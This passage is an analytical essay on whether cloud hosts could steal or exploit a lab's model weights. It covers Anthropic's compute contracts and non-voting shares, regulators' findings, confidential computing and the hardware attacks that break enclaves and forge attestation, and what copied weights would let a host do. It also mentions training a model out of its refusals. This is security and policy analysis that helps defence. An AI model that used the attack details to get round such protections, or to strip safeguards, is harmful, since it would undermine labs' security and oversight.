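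Habryka estimated around a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider attempting such a theft worth the risk within a year. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the chance was close to zero, because the theft would be a felony and getting caught would permanently damage the company.

Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model. If stealing the weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, the expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay off for shareholders as long as discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out prison, which would presumably matter more to executives than to shareholders.

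It also leaves out the host's investment in the lab. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, so it would lose a great deal if a theft damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a plan, but said this could change once AI became far more capable.

### What Anthropic owes, and who can end the contracts

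Anthropic applied on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, and had to disclose the main terms on which it buys computing. It must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft each a minimum sum "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The three minimums came to about $269 billion in the first version of the prospectus, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

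A week later Anthropic raised the figure for Google from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, bringing the total to $276.2 billion. The terms in the table come from the summary of that amended filing in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire confirms Anthropic's exit rights, based on a further amendment of November 10.

| Host | Minimum commitment | Period | When Anthropic may end the contract | When the host may end it |
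|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach | Not public |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach | Not public |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach; also block by block, for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Not public |

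Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would still owe its hosts the minimums if demand for Claude fell.

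Amazon's and Google's rights to end their hosting contracts with Anthropic are not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 documents Anthropic attached to its IPO application. They include its financing agreements with Amazon and Google and two office leases, but no cloud-hosting contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it attached, though it disclosed the 90-day notice terms in its SpaceX contracts.

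Amazon's standard customer agreement, which is public, allows Amazon to suspend an account immediately if the customer falls behind on payment or creates a security risk. Anthropic will have negotiated its own terms, but Amazon probably kept at least some of these rights.

Whatever those rights are, the minimums make a cut-off expensive for the host. If Amazon shut Anthropic out without a valid reason, that would presumably be a breach that lets Anthropic end the contract, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion.

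A host could put pressure on a lab more safely by delivering computing capacity late. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". The warning has an obvious basis, since Google needs chips for Gemini, Amazon needs them for its own Nova models, and both have other cloud customers waiting. Anthropic can cancel a block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but cancelling does not get it any chips.

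Anthropic has little spare capacity to absorb a delay. In a survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies that used Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey doesn't show that any host held chips back, since Anthropic's extremely fast sales growth could also explain the limits.

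Anthropic warned in its prospectus that hosts can also "gain insight" into its business. They learn about its plans from their contracts, because Anthropic has to tell them years ahead how much capacity it wants, and they learn more by selling its models. The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). For those sales, the host knows which companies buy Claude and how much they use, and it can offer them its own models in the same catalogue. Anthropic would also lose a sales channel if one of these hosts cut it off.

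Leaving would be slow even without the contracts. Werner points out that engineers tune a model and its training software to one type of chip, and that moving to another takes a lot of work. Anthropic has already done much of this work, and Werner calls its position "managed dependence". Patience grants that several suppliers are safer than one, but notes that the largest cloud companies own most of this capacity, which gives them considerable influence over Anthropic's costs.

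### Shares without votes

Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, including $8 billion in notes that can convert into shares. Google agreed that March to buy about $10 billion of preferred shares, which it has since done, and got an option to buy up to $10 billion more when Anthropic went public. Both have also agreed to lend Anthropic money if it meets certain conditions. At most companies, investors this large would expect a say in important decisions.

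Anthropic has avoided this by giving Amazon and Google stock without votes. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls the holders of this stock, Class N, "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares have no votes except where the law requires them, and generally become ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google seem to have nothing like the veto that Microsoft held at OpenAI.

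The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps protect Anthropic only weakly. They may benefit the investors more, since a company with a larger stake is more likely to attract regulators' attention. The cap does not limit how much money Amazon has at stake in Anthropic. Amazon has already reached 12%, and it still holds $6.2 billion of older loans that did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken it above the cap.

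### What American and British regulators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of these partnerships in January 2024. It ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their deals, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity or a part of the labs' revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, exclusivity or some control. The labs had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services. Some partners also exchanged technical information and staff.

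The staff saw three possible harms to competition. The deals could make it harder for other AI companies to get chips and engineers, and could make it more costly for a lab to change hosts. They could also give a cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not get. Anthropic gave its investors a similar warning about information 21 months later. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal. They described confidential terms mostly in general language, so readers can learn little from the report about what Amazon or Google in particular may do with Claude.

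Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had the narrower task of deciding whether each partnership amounted to a merger it could investigate. The lowest level of control that counts under UK law is "material influence" over another company's policy. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held no voting shares, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing and sell its models elsewhere. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired full control, so there was no new merger to review. The two decisions fit the contracts well, since Microsoft had a licence, a veto and, for years, exclusive hosting, while Google had none of these.

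A finding of no material influence provides little evidence about whether the weights are secure. The CMA was assessing who could influence Anthropic's business decisions, and a host with no influence over them could still have a copy of Claude on its machines that its engineers could read.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence. It closed the case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed the £70 million threshold and its market share was too low to meet the alternative test. Parliament has since raised the revenue threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic took in $17 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. If Amazon made another large investment, the CMA could probably no longer close the case because of Anthropic's size, and would have to examine how much influence Amazon has.

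## Confidential computing: hiding the weights from the host

Encrypting stored weights doesn't hide them while the model runs, since ordinary chips need the decrypted values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are not yet fast enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025).

Readable weights have to exist somewhere inside a machine that the host owns. Confidential computing uses features of the chips to lock the host out of the part of the machine that holds them. It is supposed to work even if the host wants to break in, whereas Amazon's rules against staff logging in to customers' machines work only as long as Amazon follows them.

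### How the lab's key reaches the host's machine

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote the paper with Anthropic. It presents a reference design, not a description of how Anthropic runs Claude. In this design, the lab encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file in the host's cloud and the key on a separate key server.

The host then starts a program inside an enclave, an isolated area of the machine. The hardware stops all other software, including the operating system and the host's administration tools, from reading the enclave's memory. It also disables the debugging features that engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The enclave's only channel to the outside runs through the host's software. The host can watch or block this channel, so sensitive data sent through it must be encrypted.

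The program in the enclave contains no secrets. It loads and runs a model, and the same program can serve many models. The lab has to be sure that the program doesn't also send the weights to the host, so both companies read the source code. They also have to check that the finished program matches the code. To do this, each company can build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

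Before the lab releases the key, it needs proof that the enclave contains this program, unaltered. Attestation provides that proof. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with its own secret key. Any change to the program would change the fingerprint. The signed document also includes a new public key from the enclave. Anyone can encrypt a message with this public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

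The key server checks that the signature is valid and that the fingerprint matches the approved program's. If so, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host's software passes this message along but can't read it. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

If the enclave is on the server's main processor, the weights still have to travel to the AI chips. Some AI chips support confidential computing, so the enclave can encrypt the weights again before sending them, and the chip can decrypt them on arrival. A lab can also connect the enclave to AI chips without this support, but the weights then travel unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight".

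*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's system, explains that even on a chip with confidential computing, the weights end up unencrypted in the chip's own memory. Nvidia protects them there by restricting which software can read that memory.

### Who runs the key server

The most convenient place to keep the key is the lab's account on the host's own key service. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host "essentially has access" to this service and could bypass the rules on who may decrypt, and so decrypt the weights itself.

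The lab can instead run the key server on its own machines or on another company's cloud, which keeps the key away from the host. But the lab then has to build a very secure server, connect to it over an outside network, and write the attestation check without mistakes.

The strictest option puts the key server inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so engineers would have to keep an enclave running at all times or lose the key.

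The lab should log each use of the key, wherever the key server is. For very dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. The lab also has to revoke its approval of old versions of the enclave program, because a host could otherwise start a version with a known flaw and get the key.

### Gemini on machines that Google does not own

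Google already relies on this technology to protect its Gemini models on other companies' hardware. Some banks and government agencies are not allowed to send their data to an outside cloud, so Google lets them run Gemini in their own data centers, on Google Distributed Cloud with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google's most valuable model then runs on someone else's machines, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually do.

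The hosting company Cirrascale offers a version of Google's Gemini that runs on one server without an internet connection. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's Driggers said, "We own the hardware, or the customer owns the hardware." He added that customers get the full model. According to his remarks on longform.social, the server holds the model in memory, never on a hard drive, and if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and the model is erased.

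Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is easier to restart because the host keeps an encrypted copy of the model and the enclave can request the key again over the network. A disconnected server can't contact a key server at Google, so someone presumably has to supply the model or its key on site after a shutdown.

Nvidia advertised the Google product as protection for customers' prompts and data, but Driggers said that Google cares most about protecting the model. Google lets Gemini run outside its own buildings, which is fairly good evidence that a leading lab takes the technology seriously. It is weaker evidence that the technology would stop Amazon or Microsoft, because a bank that runs Gemini on one server has little use for stolen weights, and few banks employ chip designers.

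### Chips, clusters and speed

Intel and AMD sell server processors that support enclaves, and Nvidia has offered the feature on its AI chips since the H100. Amazon has its own version in the Nitro System. Eleven cloud companies have adopted Nvidia's version, including Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A host that offers the feature may not have it switched on when running a lab's models.

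The slowdown from confidential computing used to be a good reason to leave it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with the protection on and off, using the same server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and an Intel processor. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on all eight. With very short answers, the loss reached 14%.

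These figures are for well-configured software. On unmodified software, a small model on a single chip lost 34 to 39%. With the protection on, the chips compute at normal speed, but moving data in and out of them takes longer. Serving software usually copies each new piece of text back to the main processor while the AI chip works on the next one, but the protection makes the chip wait for the copy to finish. After a software patch removed this wait, another model lost about 1% in most tests.

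Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low losses. Other figures are similar. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4 to 8% on the older H100, and Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Anthropic has promised its three main cloud hosts about $34 billion a year, so a 3% loss on all that computing would cost it roughly $1 billion a year. That is probably not too much for a company that considers the theft of its weights a serious danger.

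Training is harder to protect. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13% when they trained models on the eight chips, and software can't remove it because it comes from encrypting the constant traffic between chips. Training also needs many servers, and the protection blocks the usual direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so the data has to go through the main processors instead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect of this, but it would matter most in the largest training runs.

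Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protected area to a rack of 72 AI chips. Serving a model fits easily within that area, since even the eight B200s together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a one-terabyte model. A frontier training run does not fit in a single rack, so the technology is much better suited to protecting finished weights than the checkpoints, code and logs in a training cluster.

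Anthropic also does much of its computing on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which the speed tests don't cover. A more basic problem with using these chips on Amazon's or Google's own cloud is that the host is also the chipmaker. Attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that signs it, and here that would be the company the lab wants to keep out. An Nvidia chip in a Microsoft data center at least involves a second company.

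### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' replies

An AI chip's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that trying to open the package would probably destroy it. The server's main processor keeps its data on separate memory modules, which a technician can reach. In 2025 several research groups used this physical access to defeat enclaves.

Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, needed devices that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). They worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers published in October 2025, works on the current type. The attack takes about three minutes and requires a small piece of hardware and control of the operating system, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A host already controls the operating system and employs staff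 who open servers as part of their work.

TEE.fail recovered secret cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD processors. The researchers told SecurityWeek that they could also defeat Nvidia's attestation, because it relies on the main processor. For a lab, this may be worse than a leak of some data from memory. A host that can forge attestation could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the lab's key server would send it the key to the weights.

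Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack affects its recent server processors and repeated that it considers physical attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. Nvidia also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

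Labs should worry most about such attacks coming from the host, which has physical access to the hardware. The chipmakers can fairly reply that they never promised to stop them. Intel's list of affected processors includes the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests. They found that the protection caused little slowdown, but a host could defeat it with a cheap device.

AMD has since issued fixes for another attack that needs physical access, although it again called the attack outside its threat model. According to its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the attack could let someone run software on the processor's security component.

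A malicious host could use an attack called Fabricked to read protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestation without special equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack works through the motherboard's startup software, which cloud companies control. AMD's threat model explicitly treats that software as untrusted, so the attack falls within its scope.

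### Scattering the weights in memory

None of these attacks reads an AI chip's memory directly. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes making the contents hard to use in case someone manages to. Serving software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief with a copy of the memory could work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their weights over random blocks of memory. The lab's software keeps track of where the weights are, so the model still runs normally. CloakLM also fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.

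Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S chips with open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could copy the chip's memory and rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Models took longer to load but answered as fast as before.

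They also emulated a tap on the connection between the main processor and the AI chip. The accuracy of the stolen copy of a small classifier fell from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The results are encouraging, but the attacker wasn't very sophisticated. He rebuilt the model by trying different orders of the blocks until it gave a known correct answer. The blocks still contain readable weights, so a well-funded thief might be able to sort the blocks by patterns in the weights.

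CloakLM also assumes that the lab can trust the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Anyone who controls them can find out where the weights are. When a lab rents a virtual machine, the host runs the hypervisor, so CloakLM does little against the host as a company, though it could help against another customer or a technician with a copying device. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft more expensive rather than impossible.

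### The threat on RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a lab can stop. Security level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers professional hackers who look for easy targets, and SL3 covers criminal organisations and insiders. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

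A dishonest technician at a host fits the third level. A large cloud company that decides to steal weights is harder to place because it already has the physical access that other attackers must gain, but it probably belongs at SL4 or above. Anthropic's staff interpret its ASL-3 standard as not covering theft by such a company.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. But it requires enclaves that resist physical attacks, keep their keys inside, and run audited, signed software. It has been clear since 2025 that current Intel and AMD processors don't meet the first requirement, and both companies say they don't aim to. A lab that followed Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design perfectly on these processors would still fall short of SL4.

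Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that labs may want to hide the weights of dangerous models from their own staff as soon as training begins. This would require confidential training across a whole cluster, where the technology is weakest.

Labs may still adopt confidential computing for serving models fairly soon. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. It calls them an important step for labs that want to reach SL5.

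### What a host could still do

Confidential computing works well against a curious employee, who can't read the weights from his desk even with administrator rights. To read them, he would need to bring a device into the data center, open the right server and take over its operating system without a colleague noticing.

A determined host can work undisturbed in its own building, and the equipment for an attack costs it almost nothing. Confidential computing still forces the host to plan a deliberate break-in, so its executives can't claim that someone copied the weights by accident. If the lab runs the key server, it can also check the server's log against the machines it has rented, and might notice a key sent to a machine it doesn't recognise. These risks would deter some companies, but probably not one with as much to gain as the host in Habryka's example.

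A government that orders a host to hand over a lab's weights would at first get only an encrypted file, because the host has no readable copy. It could then send its own specialists into the data center, with more skill and money than went into TEE.fail. It could also pressure a chipmaker to help forge attestation, since chipmakers control the signing keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the US government is best placed to do this, though it could simply order an American lab to hand over its weights. Confidential computing is probably most useful against a foreign government that seizes a data center without much preparation. The readable weights disappear from the machines' memory if they lose power.

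Confidential computing doesn't prevent a host from cutting off service. Gu and colleagues write that it does not cover availability, and that whoever controls the host machine can deny service at will. The AI lab Cohere tells customers in its *Security Model* that the operator's power to stop or restart the protected environment remains a risk. A lab with its own key server can prevent a host from restarting the model, but it can't make the host keep the machines on.

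## Microsoft's own models: whether holding weights lets a host carry on the research

If a lab collapsed or left its host overnight, a host with a readable copy of the lab's best model and enough chips to run it could keep answering users' requests. A year later, its customers would want a better model, and the host would have to train one. In 2023, Nadella implied that Microsoft could do this without OpenAI, but nobody could test that claim at the time. Microsoft has since trained large models of its own, which provide some evidence.

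### What research needs besides weights

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), divides training into two stages: pretraining on text, which produces a base model, and reinforcement learning, which teaches that model to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant.

A host that loses its lab will usually have a model that has been through both stages of training, which is an awkward starting point for further research. Engineers can train a finished model further to add a skill or change how it behaves, and this works well. But a new generation usually has a different size or internal design, so the old weights don't fit and the host would have to start again from random ones. It could still use the old model to write and grade training material for the new one.

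| What the research needs | What it is for | Whether it is on a host's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Serving users; helping to train and build the next model | Yes, wherever the lab serves the model |
| Base model and other checkpoints | Starting point for new rounds of reinforcement learning | Yes, on training clusters |
| Training code | Running thousands of chips together without crashes or waste | Yes, at least the version in use |
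| Training data and scored tasks | Teaching the next model | Yes, on training clusters |
| Experimental results | Knowing which ideas worked and which failed | Partly; the logs are there, but not the discussions about them |
| Staff | Deciding what to try next | No |

A host that only serves the model has little beyond what the table's first row lists. If a host houses the lab's main training cluster, its drives also hold most of the items in the other rows, and confidential computing protects them less well there.

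Some of the stored material would be less useful than it looks. A log records that a run with a certain setting failed on its third day, but the reason someone tried that setting may be in a chat message or not written down. The host also can't copy the staff, which is why Microsoft tried to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023.

### What outsiders have done with open weights

Some labs publish their weights for anyone to download. Outsiders then have the finished model but usually little else listed in the table, much like a host that only served the model.

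They have been very good at adapting such models. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable assistant called Alpaca by training it on sample answers from an OpenAI model. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to answer questions that China's government censors.

Rebuilding the process that made a model is harder. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper about its method, but not its training data or code. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, started a project called Open-R1 to recreate the missing parts. After about four months, the project had 350,000 worked solutions to train on, generated by R1, and a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched a small one DeepSeek had already released. The project did not reproduce R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

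Nvidia got further in 2025, when it cut Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 405 to 253 billion parameters and trained it to reason, partly on R1's answers. The new model matched or beat R1 on several tests, although Meta's original weights were by then nine months old. Because Nvidia has plenty of chips and good researchers, its results are a better guide to what a large cloud company could do than those of a volunteer project. Even so, its model caught up with only the best open models and still trailed the best closed ones.

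### Microsoft's late start

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and know-how from 2019, but it didn't release a large general-purpose model trained entirely by its own staff until August 2025. That model, MAI-1-preview, used about 15,000 H100 chips and was well behind GPT-5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. If weights, chips and some knowledge of the lab's methods were enough to carry on the research, one might have expected Microsoft to release a better model sooner.

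The delay is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft made little effort for much of that time. Until October 2025, its contract reportedly barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. It also had little reason to spend billions on a substitute for models it could already build into its products. And some of its later progress probably had nothing to do with OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, along with most of the staff of his startup Inflection, and they had already trained large models.

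Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, soon after the ban ended. According to Microsoft's results, users in blind tests preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding (Tech Times, *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less*, 2026).

In October Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. Suleyman told employees that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. Business Insider reported his remarks, as cited in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品* (2026).

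Microsoft may have needed only a quarter of the computing power simply because it kept up with the field's general progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a lab can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, any competent lab that trained its model nine months after OpenAI would need only a quarter as much. Keeping up would still be a real achievement for a team that had been held back until the previous autumn.

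Suleyman softened the comparison five weeks later. OpenAI had just published its models' scores on a test of how well they predict text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on the same test, and that Suleyman called this "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was by then selling GPT-6.1. Microsoft's model had closed about five-sixths of the gap between GPT-4's score and 0.8, and somewhat less of the gap between GPT-4's score and OpenAI's best.

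Kaplan points out that this test also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The latest figures for finished products come from the seven models Microsoft released on November 17. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality for about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance for 5% of the price. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, describes a "cliff" in the model's results on another coding test, SWE-Atlas. A cheap model that nearly matches the leaders on a chosen benchmark often does worse on others, so the 98% figure probably overstates how close MAI Code 2 is to GPT-6.1 Sol.

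On the whole, Microsoft was about a generation behind OpenAI a year after the ban ended. If MAI-Base-2 has its own design and pretraining, it can't have started from OpenAI's weights. Those weights were probably still useful for measuring progress. Suleyman told staff that the October comparison was private and drew on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models. Few other companies could have checked their progress this way, because labs rarely let outsiders test their base models. Microsoft could also lawfully study and use OpenAI's methods. It is impossible to tell from the public results how much this help contributed and how much Suleyman's team worked out itself. A host that merely had custody, such as Amazon with Claude, would get much less of this help.

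### Whether the weights bring researchers with them

This assumes that people do the research. If AI models do much of it, a host that copies the weights also gains some of the researchers it lacks, and it can run as many of them as its chips allow.

The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

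METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders mostly cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

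A doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is also at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if labour and chips matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold to allow for the easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

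Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With this formula, a lab that wants to double its pace needs about 3.5 times the labour, 4.7 times the chips, or some mixture. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has good reason to give them more chips as well. Once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the speed-up drops below half. If he is right, copied weights provide less of Anthropic's speed. This matters less to a large cloud company than to an ordinary thief, because the rest of the speed comes from chips, which the company already has.

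A more serious problem for the host is that Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's researchers. A tenfold boost to a weak team may still leave it behind a strong one. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff saw "signs of life". When METR staff later asked public models to design new AI evaluations, they judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

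Models do much better when they are given a well-defined problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs the experiments on a single H100, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. If the human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient.

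Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but a host with the weights could probably train it not to refuse, as outsiders have done with open models.

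So a host with a copy of Opus 5.5 could use it to run experiments very capably and at low cost. TasteVal does not test the choice of problems, so the host might still lack anyone to decide what the model should work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the models had to work out what counted as progress, efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure. They also searched 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas with a component that did not exist in the literature and found none, but they found none in the human submissions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

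How much this matters depends on how fully AI automates the research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when algorithmic progress could sustain itself. If AI runs the whole lab, progress could sustain itself over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it could do so only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Before full automation, a host would probably still need to hire good people. Afterwards, the staff row in the table would matter much less, and a copy of the weights would be far more dangerous.

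That may not be far off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

### How fast a copy ages

A copied model stays fixed while the lab keeps improving. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, the lab could train an equally good model six months later with about 2.4 times less computing power (the square root of six). If the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled, as METR's findings suggest it may have at Anthropic, this factor grows faster.

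| Age of the copy | Factor at sixfold gains a year | Factor at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 36 |

A factor of 2.4 is small. OpenAI is thought to have used roughly 70 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and on a logarithmic scale 2.4 is about a fifth of that increase. Most customers would hardly mind a six-month-old model if it were cheap. A factor of 36, however, is most of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the same scale.

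The copy may become outdated faster as a researcher. The experimental efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a six-month-old copy would be about a quarter as efficient as the newest model. The trend is steep partly because it measures efficiency. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. A host could also make up some of the difference by letting the copy think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an older Claude model do this, its efficiency rose by 38% at about 53% higher cost. That gain equals about six weeks of progress on the trend, but it was within the margin of error.

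The host's copy is also likely to be out of date from the start. Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a host that only serves customers may never receive the unreleased ones. The host would then start behind the lab by the time between internal use and release.

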